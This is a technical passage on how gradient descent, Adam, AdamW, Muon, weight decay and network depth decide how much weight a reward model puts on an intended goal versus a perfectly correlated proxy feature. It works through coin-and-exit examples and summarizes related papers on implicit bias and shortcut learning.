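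Blocking, which Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s, is the effect of inherited weight. An animal first learns that a light predicts food, then gets the light and a tone together with food, and afterwards does not respond to the tone alone. In the model, the light already predicts the food, so c - V_total is zero and the tone gains no weight. If the light is the exit and the tone is the coin, this corresponds to starting at (0, 1). If the animal has only partly learned that the light predicts food, it corresponds to starting at (0, 0.6).

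The model may describe animals less well than it describes reward models. Maes and colleagues reported in 2016 that fifteen attempts to produce blocking had all failed, although Soto argued in 2018 that current learning theories predict those failures, given the kind of stimuli used. The model also assumes that only a cue's present strength matters, whereas animals relearn an association faster if they have learned and lost it before. In a two-weight reward model trained by plain gradient descent, both blocking and the dependence on present strength alone follow exactly from the update rule.

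### Logistic loss and the max-margin direction

With squared error, the weights stop growing once s reaches c. With preference learning, they can grow without limit. If people always prefer the run that reaches both the coin and the exit, a larger s always makes their choices more probable. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite s, so the weights keep growing, although their direction can settle.

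For a comparison in which the feature difference is (a, b), the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(-s)), and a gradient step adds

η·(a, b) / (1 + exp(s))

to the weights. This is again a multiple of (a, b), so a start at zero gives the same shares as before. From any other start, D still never changes, but s now grows without limit, and the inherited difference becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total. With a = b = 1 and a start at (0, 1), the coin's share is 1/2 - 1/(2·s). At a learning rate of 0.5 it reaches about 30 percent after 10 steps, 43 percent after a thousand and 46 percent after a million. Under squared error with c = 1, it would have stayed at zero.

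Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result. Their theorem covers data that some linear rule classifies perfectly, a small enough constant learning rate and any starting point. After t steps the weights equal

ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the Euclidean max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and the residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Because the first term grows and the residual does not, the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ. For the coin and the exit, ŵ is the minimum Euclidean-norm fit for c = 1, so the shares approach the minimum-norm split.

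The weights approach the max-margin direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues point out that the loss falls about as fast as 1/t, while the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t. If an engineer stops training when the loss looks negligible, the reward model may still have much of the split between goal and proxy that it inherited from its starting weights.

The fading also requires that people always prefer the run with coin and exit. If they prefer it only 73 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the weights stop growing when s is about 1, and inherited weight persists as it does under squared error. A model that starts at (0, 1) with a = b = 1 then already fits the choices, so its weight on the coin stays at 0.

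### Adam

In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and random sampling of examples did not change the limiting direction, but Adam did. When they multiplied one of two features by 20 and trained for two million passes over the data, gradient descent approached the Euclidean max-margin direction but Adam did not.

Adam, a standard optimizer for training large language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average m of that weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and at each step it subtracts

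η·m / (√v + ε)

from the weight. The stability constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

In the coin levels, the gradient at step t is h_t·(a, b) for some number h_t. The average m is therefore M·(a, b), where M is a running average of the h_t. Similarly, v is V·(a², b²), where V is a running average of the h_t², so √v is √V·(a, b). If ε is negligible, dividing m by √v cancels a and b, and the step is a multiple of (1, 1).

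Starting from zero, Adam keeps the two weights equal and reaches the fit with the smallest maximum norm. The coin's share is a/(a + b) and the exit's is b/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 3, the exit contributes 75 percent, compared with 90 percent under gradient descent. Adam also carries over the starting weights, but it preserves w_g - w_p instead of D and divides the shortfall between the coin and the exit in the ratio a to b.

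Wilson and colleagues prove a more general version for least squares. Suppose the data can be fit exactly with weights that are all the same size, where each weight has the same sign as the sum, over all examples, of its feature times the outcome. Then Adam and two related methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, all converge to that fit when they start at zero. The coin levels satisfy this condition because both sums are positive and equal weights can fit the rewards exactly.

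"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" uses this result to construct a case in which equal weights are harmful. The first feature of each example equals its label, 1 or -1. The next two features are always 1, and each example also has a few features that are 1 for it alone. When positive labels outnumber negative ones, AdaGrad gives the first three features the same positive weight τ. The features unique to training examples are zero on a new example, so its score is τ·(label + 2). This is positive for either label, so the classifier calls every new example positive. The minimum Euclidean-norm fit classifies all new examples correctly if more than a quarter of the training examples are positive.

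When the only features are the coin (the intended goal) and the exit (the proxy), Adam brings both shares closer to one half than gradient descent does. This raises the coin's share if the exit has the larger scale, and lowers it if the coin does. For example, when the coin's scale is a = 3 and the exit's is b = 1, the coin's share is 90 percent under gradient descent and 75 percent under Adam.

With logistic loss, Adam converges to the direction with the largest margin relative to the maximum norm. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* for linear models with ε set to zero, learning rates that fall to zero but have an infinite sum, and gradients that are initially nonzero in every coordinate. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number t, the shortfall from the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(-1/4),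 far faster than the 1/log t rate of gradient descent. In the coin and exit example, a·w_g + b·w_p is largest at (1, 1) when neither weight can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the theorem agrees with the direct calculation.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the maximum-norm result for linear models to constant learning rates, provided that the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries. In the coin levels, the gradient always points along (a, b) or directly opposite. The paper also shows that the result can fail for deeper networks at the same constant rate.

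### Small batches

These theorems assume that every step uses the whole training set, which is rare in practice. In *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the max-margin direction under the Euclidean norm, while full-batch Adam converges to the one under the maximum norm. One such dataset consists of the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, -2), (3, 3, -3, -3) and (4, -4, 4, -4).

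The difference comes from v. With one example per step, v averages the squares of the individual gradients, not the square of their average. All entries within each of the four vectors have the same absolute value, so v is the same for every coordinate. Dividing by √v then changes only the length of the step, so Adam behaves like a form of gradient descent. In the full-batch gradient, positive and negative entries partly cancel, by different amounts in different coordinates, and dividing by √v undoes those differences.

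None of this affects the coin levels, because every single-example gradient there is a multiple of (a, b). This makes √v a multiple of (a, b) for any batch size, so the weights stay equal. The result of Baek and colleagues matters once a dataset contains examples that point in different directions.

Simpler relatives of Adam depend less on the batch. Baek and colleagues prove that Signum, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of m, converges to the maximum-norm solution for any batch size if its running average is long enough. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) find that momentum brings small-batch training close to the full-batch solution for a wider family of such methods, and that the remaining gap vanishes as the batches grow or the average lengthens.

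### The stability constant

Under logistic loss with unanimous choices, Adam with any positive ε in theory ends at the Euclidean split. The gradients shrink towards zero, so √v eventually falls far below ε. Adam then divides every weight's update by roughly ε, which makes it nearly equivalent to gradient descent with momentum.

In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) work out how long this takes. They find that Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent long before the weights reach a given Euclidean margin. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, the change in the steps takes a time proportional to log(1/ε)², while the weights need a time that grows as a power of 1/ε to reach the margin. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore makes the change in the steps take about four times as long, but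 roughly squares the time the weights need.

The delay occurs because the weights are already large when the steps change, with a size proportional to log(1/ε). Changing the direction of a long weight vector requires moving it a comparable distance. But each step is tiny by then, and the total distance travelled grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

A rough calculation for the coin and the exit uses a = 1, b = 3, ε = 10⁻⁸, unanimous choices and a constant learning rate of 0.001. The two weights grow equally until exp(-s) is about equal to ε, at s ≈ 18.4 and weights of about (4.6, 4.6). From then on they move along (1, 3), and the exit's share rises from 75 percent towards 90. It is halfway there, at 82.5 percent, when s has doubled to about 37 and exp(s) has reached about 10¹⁶. Since exp(s) grows by about 10·η/ε, or one million, per step, getting halfway takes about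 ten billion steps.

Fan and Szepesvári tested their predictions on eight artificial datasets, each with 64 examples and 128 features. At ε = 10⁻¹¹, the smallest value they tried, about 83 percent of the gap between the maximum-norm and Euclidean solutions remained by the time the steps closely resembled gradient steps. Their theory covers full-batch training with falling learning rates.

Under squared error, Adam's constant ε hardly matters, because by the time the gradients are as small as ε, the predicted reward is almost exactly c and almost no weight is left to divide. The same holds for logistic loss when people's choices are not unanimous. For most practical reward fits with Adam starting from zero weights, the relevant shares are therefore a/(a + b) and b/(a + b).

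### Two kinds of weight decay under Adam

For plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights at each step is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) shows that the two differ under Adam, and introduces AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly and doesn't include the shrinkage in m and v. In the notation of *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), an AdamW step replaces W with W - η·(Ĝ + λ·W), where Ĝ is Adam's normalized gradient.

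With a = 1 and b = 3, the choice between the two changes the learned reward. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam can converge only where the gradient of loss plus penalty is zero. Dividing that gradient by positive numbers does not change where it is zero, so Adam ends at the ridge solution, where the exit contributes 90 percent of the reward. Adam's equal weights are then only temporary. Under AdamW, the normalized gradient changes both weights by the same amount and the decay multiplies both by the same factor, so equal weights stay equal while ε is negligible, and the exit contributes 75 percent. If the weights start unequal, each AdamW step shrinks their difference by the factor 1 - η·λ. This removes the inherited split at the rate shown in the table above, but leaves equal weights instead of the ridge split.

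The AdamW result can also be derived from a squared penalty. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* proves that if each weight's gradient is divided by a fixed number, decoupled decay is equivalent to a squared penalty in which each squared weight is multiplied by its divisor. For the coin and the exit, the divisors are proportional to a and b, so the penalty is proportional to a·w_g² + b·w_p². Minimizing this along the line a·w_g + b·w_p = c requires 2·a·w_g = μ·a and 2·b·w_p = μ·b for some number μ, so the two weights are equal. The proposition does not directly cover Adam, whose divisors change at every step, but in the coin levels the ratio of the two divisors is always a to b.

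Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in size. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.25) all fit the rewards exactly and are far below that limit, so the theorem does not determine how AdamW divides the weight. It does determine the division when people's choices are unanimous, because the logistic loss then pushes both weights up to the limit, at (10, 10).

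### Muon and steepest descent

Many optimizers approximate steepest descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps of a given size. They split the weight differently because they measure step size differently. Li and colleagues list several cases. The Euclidean norm gives normalized gradient descent, in which every step has the same length, and the maximum norm gives sign descent, which Adam resembles. For a general p-norm, the best step for the coin and the exit satisfies the same condition as the minimum p-norm fit, so steepest descent from zero divides the weight the same way as that fit. Steepest descent under the absolute-value norm is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

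The table compares three such step directions, including a start with some weight already on the exit.

| Method | Step direction for a = 1, b = 3 | Exit's share from (0, 0), c = 1 | Exit's share from (0, 0.2), c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, plain or normalized | (1, 3) | 90% | 96% |
| Sign descent, Adam with negligible ε | (1, 1) | 75% | 90% |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 100% | 100% |

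Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, works on whole matrices of weights, but it belongs in the first row when it trains a single weight vector. Any gradient matrix G can be written as U·Σ·Vᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly G acts along each matching pair of columns. Muon replaces the nonzero singular values with 1 and moves along U·Vᵀ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes this as steepest descent under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

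A single weight vector is a matrix with one row. Its gradient h·(a, b) has only one singular value, its Euclidean length. Muon replaces that value with 1, which divides the gradient by its length. So Muon moves along (a, b) in steps of fixed length, preserves D, and gives the minimum Euclidean-norm shares from a zero start. *Muon as a Residual Connection* also gives a version that multiplies the step by the sum of the singular values. For a single vector, this restores the gradient's original length, so the version is ordinary gradient descent. This case is unusual because Muon is designed primarily for matrices, as *Muon-OGD* (2026) notes. In a matrix with several rows and columns, Muon equalizes the singular values, but a single vector has only one, so there is nothing to equalize.

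## Deeper models and learned features

So far, each weight has been a single trained number. In a neural network, an input's effect on the output depends on products of trained numbers from several layers. This changes how training divides the reward between the coin and the exit, even when the model is still a weighted sum of the two. The simplest model of this kind is a diagonal linear network, in which each feature has its own set of trained numbers, called factors, and its weight is their product. As before, uncited results are short calculations for the coin and the exit.

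### Multiplicative growth

Suppose each chain has two equal factors, so that w_g = u_g² and w_p = u_p². The predicted reward is still s = a·w_g + b·w_p, but gradient descent now adjusts u_g and u_p. The squared error Z·(c - s)² falls at the rate 4·Z·(c - s)·a·u_g as u_g grows. With K short for 4·η·Z·(c - s), one step therefore multiplies

u_g by 1 + K·a and u_p by 1 + K·b.

In a model with one number per weight, each step adds an amount to the weight. Here each step raises the weight by a percentage, and the percentage is higher for the feature with the larger scale. As with compound interest, a small difference in rates becomes a large difference in results if the growth goes on for long enough. With very small steps, the weights at any time are

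w_g = w_g(0)·x^a and w_p = w_p(0)·x^b,

where w_g(0) and w_p(0) are the starting weights. The number x is the same for both features and rises from 1 until s reaches c.

If a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and both weights start at 10⁻⁶, then when the coin's weight w_g has grown by a factor of x, the exit's weight w_p has grown by a factor of x². Training ends when the predicted reward, 10⁻⁶·x + 2·10⁻⁶·x², reaches 1. This happens at x ≈ 707, where w_g is about 0.0007 and w_p is about 0.4996. The exit then contributes 99.93 percent of the predicted reward, compared with 80 percent when gradient descent trains the weights directly. For the two features to contribute equally, the coin's weight would have to start at 0.001, a thousand times larger than the exit's.

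If the scales are equal, both weights grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. When a = b = c = 1, weights that start at two millionths for the coin and one millionth for the exit end at (0.667, 0.333). Direct training from the same start would instead preserve the difference of one millionth, so the weights would end almost equal.

Random starting values therefore matter much more here than in the earlier example of direct training, where random starting weights gave the coin's final share a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If u_g and u_p start at independent, normally distributed values with the same spread, the coin's final share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, however small the starting values are. In about 41 percent of runs, one of the two features has a share above 90 percent.

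A weight that starts at exactly zero stays there, because any percentage of zero is zero. For example, starting weights of (0, 0.6) end at (0, 1), whereas direct training ends at (0.2, 0.8).

### Large and small starting values

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version that allows negative weights and can start from zero. Each weight is a difference of two squares, and all the factors start at the same value α. As one square grows, the other shrinks, so the weights are

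w_g = α²·(x^a - x^(-a)) and w_p = α²·(x^b - x^(-b)).

If α is large, x has to rise only slightly above 1 to fit the reward. Close to 1, x^a - x^(-a) is nearly proportional to a, so the weights are nearly a multiple of (a, b) and the split is the minimum Euclidean-norm one. If α is tiny, x has to become large, the negative powers vanish, and the growth is multiplicative as before. With a = c = 1, the exit's share is:

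| Starting value α | Exit's share, b = 2 | Exit's share, b = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of large α | 80% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 99.93% | 79% |
| Limit of small α | 100% | 100% |

Woodworth and colleagues prove the general result for squared error and infinitely small steps. If training fits the data exactly, it ends at the fit that minimizes the sum over all weights of α²·q(w/α²), where

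q(z) = 2 - √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the minimum Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z|·log|z|, and as α goes to zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest absolute-value norm. The large-α case is called the kernel regime, because the factors hardly change relative to their starting values and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The small-α case is called the rich regime.

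Their second theorem shows that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the Euclidean solution, but α must be exponentially small to get close to the absolute-value one. The last column of the table illustrates this. When the exit's scale is only 10 percent larger than the coin's, α has to be about 2·10⁻¹¹ before the exit contributes 99 percent.

Woodworth and colleagues consider the rich regime useful because it can find the few features that matter among many. If r of d independent features matter, the small-α solution needs on the order of r·log d examples, while the large-α solution needs on the order of d. When two features always occur together, the same bias toward few features selects the one with the larger scale, which may be the proxy.

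Under logistic loss with unanimous choices, s and x both grow without limit. If b is larger than a, the exit's share then approaches 100 percent from any positive starting weights, though it can do so extremely slowly. With a = 1, b = 2 and starting weights of 1 in the two-factor network, the share reaches 90 percent at s = 45, when the loss has fallen to about 3·10⁻²⁰.

### More layers and unequal starting factors

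The factors of different features can start at different values. If the coin's factors start r times as large as the exit's, the ratio of the coin's contribution to the exit's approaches r²·a²/b² as the starting values grow. As the starting values shrink toward zero, the effect of r disappears in a two-layer network with unequal scales.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) shows that this is no longer true with three or more layers. If all the starting factors shrink towards zero together, with their relative sizes fixed, training ends at the fit that minimizes a modified absolute-value norm that multiplies the size of each weight by a number t. In a standard two-layer network, t is the same for every feature. In deeper networks, it depends on the relative sizes of the feature's starting factors and on the sign of its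 weight.

They explain this by how long a weight takes to grow from almost nothing to a noticeable size. That time is a distance, which depends on the starting factors, divided by a speed, which depends on how strongly the feature correlates with the reward. The weight with the shortest time grows first. In the coin levels, the speeds are in the ratio a to b, so the coin's weight grows first if its distance divided by a is less than the exit's distance divided by b. Once the first feature fits the reward, no error is left to make the other weight grow.

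For a three-layer chain whose factors all start at u(0), the distance is proportional to 1/u(0). The coin therefore takes nearly all the weight if both starting values are small and a·u_g(0) is larger than b·u_p(0). For example, suppose a = 1, b = 2, and the factors start at 0.003 for the coin and 0.001 for the exit. The coin ends with almost the whole reward in the three-layer network, but the exit ends with 99.4 percent of it in a two-layer network with the same starting factors.

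The theorem of Zhao and colleagues excludes ties. For example, when coin and exit features have equal scales in a standard two-layer network, the split depends on the initial ratio. They also note that infinitely small starting values are impractical. Their experiment used a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and high-precision arithmetic software.

### Fully connected networks and Adam

Multiplicative growth favours the larger feature so strongly only because each feature has its own chain of weights. In a fully connected linear network, every feature feeds into every hidden unit. At each unit, the gradients of the coin and exit weights are in the ratio a to b, so that pair of weights moves along (a, b). If the weights start small, the overall weights therefore end up nearly a multiple of (a, b), as they do without a hidden layer. A real agent may lie between these cases, depending on whether it detects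 coins and exits with separate parts of its network.

Adam also removes the advantage from compounding. In the two-factor diagonal network, the gradients of u_g and u_p are in the ratio a to b as long as the factors are equal. Adam divides out the scales, so factors that start equal remain equal, as do the weights. For a = 1, b = 2 and a small start, the exit's share is:

| Linear model | Gradient descent | Adam, negligible ε |
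|---|---|---|
| One number per weight | 80% | 67% |
| Fully connected, two layers | 80% | 67% |
| Diagonal, two factors, weights starting at 10⁻⁶ | 99.93% | 67% |

The choice of optimizer can therefore matter far more in a network with separate chains than in a plain linear model.

### Predictivity and availability

The models above take features as fixed inputs, but a network that receives pixels has to extract its features first, and some are easier to extract than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in training, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Coin and exit have equal predictivity in the coin levels, so any preference between them must come from availability or from the starting weights.

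Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties independently by generating artificial data with two hidden variables, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each was a noisy signal of a label of 1 or -1. The core feature's sign matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut's sign matched it 90 percent of the time or less. They multiplied each variable by an amplification factor, which plays the role of the scales a and b, and placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. In further experiments, they made a feature harder to extract by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network.

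The networks were trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features disagreed. A reliance score compared how closely a network's answers followed each feature. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the statistically optimal classifier, which is subtracted because some use of the shortcut is justified when it carries information.

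The standard network had eight layers and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. When the two features were equally predictive, it relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53 on a scale with a maximum of 1. At an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85 percent, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. Networks also relied more on features that had passed through fewer random layers.

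The same pattern appeared in images where the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut's shape was four times as large as the other, the model still favoured it even if its colour was the less reliable signal. In the coin levels, an exit wall that fills a side of the screen would have a similar advantage over a small coin.

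### Why "unbiased" linear networks still favour the larger feature

Hermann and colleagues' first theorem contains the squared-scale rule, although their report that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability seems to contradict it. They consider a wide linear network in the limit where the variation within each class shrinks to zero. All training inputs then lie at two opposite points, so the two features are perfectly correlated, as in the coin levels.

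Let the hidden variables be z_g and z_p, with typical values μ_g and μ_p for the positive class, and let a and b be the amplifications. The network's input is then (a·z_g, b·z_p). By Theorem 1, the fitted function is a multiple of the product of this input with (a·μ_g, b·μ_p), which makes the prediction

(a²·μ_g·z_g + b²·μ_p·z_p) / (2·(a²·μ_g² + b²·μ_p²)).

This multiplies each hidden variable by its squared amplification. If the features are equally predictive, then μ_g = μ_p, and their contributions on a training example are in the ratio a² to b², as in the minimum Euclidean-norm fit.

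The claim of no bias comes from Theorem 3, which uses a different measure. Hermann and colleagues slightly change the amplification of one feature in a formula for the fitted function, scale the old and new functions to the same overall size, and calculate how well they align. In a linear network, the change only multiplies the whole function by a constant, which the scaling removes. The alignment stays at exactly 1, so its derivatives are zero for both features. This would be true even with a = 1 and b = 100, where the exit contributes 99.99 percent.

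The formula also keeps the direction of the original fit. Training a new network on the changed features would give a different direction and therefore a different split between coin and exit. Theorem 3 is correct about its sensitivity measure, but it does not show that linear networks divide weight regardless of scale.

In a ReLU network, the fitted function has two components, and changing one feature's amplification changes their relative sizes. Rescaling the output does not undo this change, so the measure detects a difference. Using an approximate formula for wide ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues find that the first difference appears in the ninth derivative. When the features are equally predictive, this difference always favors the more amplified one.

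Their experiments also found relatively little bias in linear networks, but for a different reason. The two features in these experiments were noisy and sometimes disagreed, so the data determined both weights. Amplifying a feature scaled its noise as well as its signal. This only changed the feature's units, which does not affect a least-squares fit with a unique solution.

The result would differ if the noise had the same size in both inputs. Suppose independent noise of variance V affects the recorded coin and exit values, and the average of z² is 1. Least squares then has a unique solution,

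w = c·(a, b) / (a² + b² + V),

with contributions in the ratio a² to b². This is the ridge split, with V in the role of the penalty. Noise that does not grow with the feature therefore restores the advantage of the larger scale.

### Frequency and variation within groups

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find a related effect for features that appear in different numbers of examples. They analyse wide linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Training reduces the error separately along certain directions, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. In the coin levels, (a, b) has a positive eigenvalue, while the undetermined direction (b, -a) has an eigenvalue of zero, so training never changes the weights along it. Lim and colleagues show that directions associated with larger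 clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

They also ask why the shortcut keeps its influence after training has converged. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the final weight along the direction of a cluster has the size

π·m / (V + π·m²),

where π is the fraction of examples in the cluster, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and no variance, every cluster has a weight of 1, however rare it is. With V = 0.5, a cluster that contains 95 percent of the examples has a weight of 0.66, and one with 5 percent has a weight of 0.09. The variation acts like a ridge penalty, and it costs the rare cluster most.

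Lim and colleagues note that moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, which they see as a limit on what can be inferred from eigenvalues. This mismatch between eigenvalue and weight largely disappears if one looks at contributions instead of weights. At the centre of a cluster, the contribution is the weight times m, the centre's distance from the origin. This equals π·m²/(V + π·m²), which always rises with m.

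Lim and colleagues tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of birds, where the background is the shortcut, and on photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognize blond hair. In both, the labels that matched the shortcut aligned better with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than the correct labels did. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the shortcut labels' alignment increased as they enlarged the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels.

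### SGD and Adam on networks with a spurious feature

For a linear model, Adam brings the shares of coin and exit closer to one half than gradient descent does. Experiments on image classifiers roughly test whether this also holds for networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches of examples.

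One experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues closely resembles the coin levels. They trained two-layer networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a red 2×2 patch in the top left corner and every one or two had a green patch, so colour and digit were perfectly correlated. The test images had the colours swapped. A network that relied only on the patch would get every test image wrong, and one that relied only on the digit would be unaffected. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6 percent of the test images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86 percent correctly.

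They also compared each network with a linear classifier trained on the same task. The SGD network made the same prediction as the classifier on 95.5 percent of test images, and the Adam network did so on 84 percent. They conclude that SGD tends to learn simpler decision rules, while Adam uses more varied features. For a two-layer ReLU network trained on artificial data, they prove that gradient descent learns to use one of two informative inputs, while a simplified Adam without running averages learns to use both.

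Adam also did better when the correlation was imperfect. In one set of images, the top half showed a digit that matched the label 95 percent of the time, and the bottom half showed a car or truck that always matched it. Accuracy on the worst-performing group, where digit and vehicle disagreed, was 0.8 percent with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. When Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on this group rose to 71.0 and 84.7 percent. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles, but their original last layers hardly used it.

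In a third task, with 50 binary inputs, the correct label depended on eight inputs and a spurious feature depended on one. Test accuracy was 89.6 percent with SGD and 97.9 percent with Adam. After similar retraining, the correlation of the network's output with the core feature was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam.

The last two results fit the linear prediction if the simple feature has the larger effective scale, since Adam then shifts weight towards the complex one. The patch experiment fits less well. The SGD network already followed the digit in two thirds of the test images. If digit and patch were single features, the digit would have had the larger share in those images and Adam should have reduced that share, but the digit's influence grew instead.

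However, a digit covers many pixels, and the rule for copies of a feature offers a possible explanation. In a linear model, k pixels of brightness v count in proportion to k·v² under gradient descent and k·v under Adam. Compared with gradient descent, Adam therefore shifts weight from small bright patches to features made of many grey pixels.

### Muon and the brightness of a pixel

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) varied the strength of the spurious feature in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They trained a convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits and added one pixel to each training image, in a position that identified the digit. One test set had no added pixels. In another, each image had the pixel for a different digit, so the network's prediction could match the digit or the pixel but not both.

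With the pixel at intensity 1, the network trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit for much of training and began to use the pixel late. The network trained with Muon used both from an early stage. At the end of training, when the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often.

Dragutinović and colleagues varied the pixel's intensity and measured the highest accuracy that each network reached on digits without pixels. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. Their explanation is that SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all features at the same rate. Learning the strongest feature first helps when that feature is the digit and hurts when it is the pixel.

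This crossover agrees with the linear comparison of gradient descent and Adam, where Adam evens out the scales and so helps the intended feature only if the proxy has the larger scale. It also resembles the diagonal network, where gradient descent gives nearly all the weight to the larger feature and Adam does not.

Two other findings do not fit the linear model. In that model, the shares stay constant throughout training when the weights start at zero, but the SGD network's reliance on the pixel changed over time. Evening out the scales of two features in the linear model can shrink the larger feature's lead but cannot reverse it, whereas switching the network from SGD to Muon at intensity 1 did reverse the lead.

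In the coin levels, the first layer's gradient has only one nonzero singular value, even in a fully connected linear network, so Muon would not treat the features more evenly than gradient descent does. The digit experiment had ten pixel positions and many handwriting styles, so digit and pixel could affect different singular values, which Muon then made equal.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that SGD could do better than Adam at intensity 1, the opposite of the result with coloured patches. The rule for copies of a feature cannot explain both findings. Under that rule, Adam should do better here too, because the digit again covers many grey pixels and the spurious feature is a single bright one. The experiments also used different networks, and a convolutional network does not have a separate weight for each pixel, as the linear model does, because it applies the same weights at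 many positions in the image.

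## When a few training examples separate the features

A separating example is a training example in which one of the two features occurs without the other. Suppose that a fraction e of the levels have an exit but no coin, and that reaching the exit in them earns nothing. The other levels have both and pay a reward of 1. With a = b = c = 1, the mean squared error is

(1 - e)·(1 - w_g - w_p)² + e·w_p².

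This is zero only at the weights (1, 0), however small e is. Levels with a coin, no exit and a reward of 1 would give the same weights. One separating example is therefore enough to determine the weights if the model fits its training data exactly and has no other features. In practice, one of these two conditions often fails.

### What a penalty leaves behind

Ridge regression adds L·(w_g² + w_p²) to this error. Because the error is now an average instead of a sum, L is the earlier λ divided by the number of levels. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

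L·w_g = (1 - e)·(1 - w_g - w_p) and (L + e)·w_p = (1 - e)·(1 - w_g - w_p).

The right-hand sides are equal, so

w_p / w_g = L / (L + e).

With L = 0.01 and e = 0.001, the ratio is 0.91 and the weights are about (0.52, 0.47), close to the even split that occurs without separating examples. With e = 0.1, the ratio is 0.09 and the weights are about (0.91, 0.08). The exit loses most of its weight only when e is well above L.

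With a total penalty λ and m separating examples, the ratio is λ/(λ + m), which does not depend on the number of ordinary levels. But training software often averages the error over examples and keeps L fixed, in which case each additional ordinary level lowers e and raises the exit's relative weight.

With unequal scales, the exit's contribution divided by the coin's is (b²/a²)·L/(L + e·b²). Increasing the exit's scale raises this ratio toward a limit of L/(e·a²). With a = 1 and L = 0.01, the limit is 10 for e = 0.001 and 0.1 for e = 0.1. With equal scales and e = 0, all nonnegative splits of the weight tie under the lasso, but even a tiny positive e breaks the tie and brings the exit's weight to zero.

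Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ridge regression when the intended and spurious features are long vectors and the outcome depends only on the intended feature and noise. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the intended feature in an input with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original outcome. Without a penalty, this covariance is zero on average, but a ridge penalty can make it substantial.

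They relate its size to how much the spurious feature still varies once the intended one is known. If a digit and a colour each take the values 1 and -1, with correlation α, this remaining variance is 1 - α². With plenty of data, the ridge ratio for the pair is α·L/(L + 1 - α²), the same form as the ratio for the exit and the coin.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest test error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and rises with the penalty. In their setting, an engineer who tunes the penalty on held-out data from the same source will therefore leave some weight on the proxy.

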